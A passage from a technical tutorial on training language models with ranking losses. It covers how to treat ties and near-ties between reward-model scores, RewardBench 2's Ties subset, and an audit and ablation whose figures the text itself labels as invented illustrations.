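Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $n_c$ is the number that the two rankings order the same way, $n_d$ is the number they order opposite ways, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the first and second rankings. With A and B marked as tied, τ-b is 0.55 whichever of them the model puts first. The developer should compare this with 0.91 rather than 1, because the model never produces an exact tie and 0.91 is therefore the highest τ-b it can reach here.

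Judges who compare the outputs of two models should also be able to declare a tie. A language model used as a judge should see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order can count as a tie.

Finally, the developer checks average response length and the probability of good responses. Adjusting for length can remove most of an apparent gain, as it did for Mallows-RMJ on AlpacaEval. To check the probability, the developer records the mean log-probability of a fixed set of good responses before and after training. A large drop is a warning sign, as in the mathematics experiment, and ranking accuracy alone would not reveal it.

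### Testing the scorer with RewardBench 2

A benchmark can show whether a reward model is likely to exaggerate small differences. The Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (2025) contains prompts with several valid answers. For instance, a request to name a prime number below 10 has four.

The Ties score combines two conditions. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones. The second condition matters for ranking losses because a reward model that fails it can score two correct answers further apart than a correct answer and an incorrect one.

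Suppose A and B are correct and C and D are wrong. The correct answers' scores differ by 0.1, and the lower of them is 1.4 above C's, so the reward model meets both conditions. If C is also correct, the correct answers' scores differ by up to 1.5, and C's score is 1.5 above D's. The reward model still scores every correct answer above the wrong one, but the margin between them no longer exceeds the spread among the correct answers.

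Not every study reports this subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it as unsuited to its evaluation, leaving 1,763 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases. The 102 excluded cases are only 5 percent of the total but determine a sixth of the official score, which weights the six subsets equally. A developer choosing a reward model to rank responses should therefore look up the Ties score itself.

### An audit for near-ties

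A developer can score part of a dataset a second time to find out how common near-ties are in it, which a benchmark cannot show. If the first scorer is a reward model, the second score has to come from another model or from people.

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer samples 500 lists of four responses, which contain 3,000 pairs. A second reward model scores the same responses, and the developer counts how often it disagrees with the first about which response in a pair is better.

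| Gap according to the first model | Pairs | Disagreements | Share | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.25 | 420 | 202 | 48% | 40% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 410 | 168 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 730 | 219 | 30% | 18% |
| 1 to 2 | 970 | 136 | 14% | 8% |
| Over 2 | 470 | 19 | 4% | 2% |

If the two models have the same error rate $e$ and their errors are independent, they disagree on a fraction $2e(1-e)$ of the pairs. The last column gives $e$ calculated from the disagreement rate. The true error rates may be higher, because reward models trained on similar data share biases, such as a preference for long answers. Having people judge about 100 of the closest pairs, with ties allowed, would help reveal these shared errors.

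The developer treats pairs as doubtful if their estimated error rate is above 25 percent, which sets the threshold at a gap of 0.5. These pairs make up 28 percent of the sample and half of the disagreements. In the four-response example, this threshold removes only the comparison of A and B. The SFT term would still favor A, so the developer should also pick the SFT target at random from the responses tied for first place.

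RRHF and SLiC can skip the doubtful pairs directly. A developer who prefers a Plackett-Luce loss can use the version of GraphDPO without classes.

The next step is to train one model on all pairs, a second without the doubtful pairs, and a third with the same number of pairs removed at random. The third is a control, since a smaller dataset can itself change the result. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. The averages below are invented examples of results on new prompts, and "close" again means a gap under 0.5.

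| Measurement | All pairs | Doubtful pairs removed | Random pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with first scorer, close pairs | 58% | 51% | 57% |
| Agreement with second scorer, close pairs | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Agreement with first scorer, gaps over 1 | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Change in mean log-probability of good responses | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.13 |
| Average response length in tokens | 236 | 214 | 233 |

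The model trained on all pairs reproduces the first scorer's order on close pairs, but the second scorer's scores do not support that order. The model also writes longer answers and assigns good responses lower probability. Removing random pairs barely changes these results, so the improvement in the middle column comes from which pairs the developer removed.

Finally, a judge compares the first two models on 1,000 prompts. The model trained without doubtful pairs wins 250 times, loses 210 times and ties 540 times. Its lead of 40 is about 1.9 times the standard deviation expected by chance among the 460 decided comparisons, which is suggestive but not conclusive. If the judge had to pick a winner every time and split the ties evenly, the model would still lead by 40, at 520 to 480. But that lead would be only about 1.3 times the standard deviation, because forced verdicts would add noise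 to the evaluation, as they do to training.
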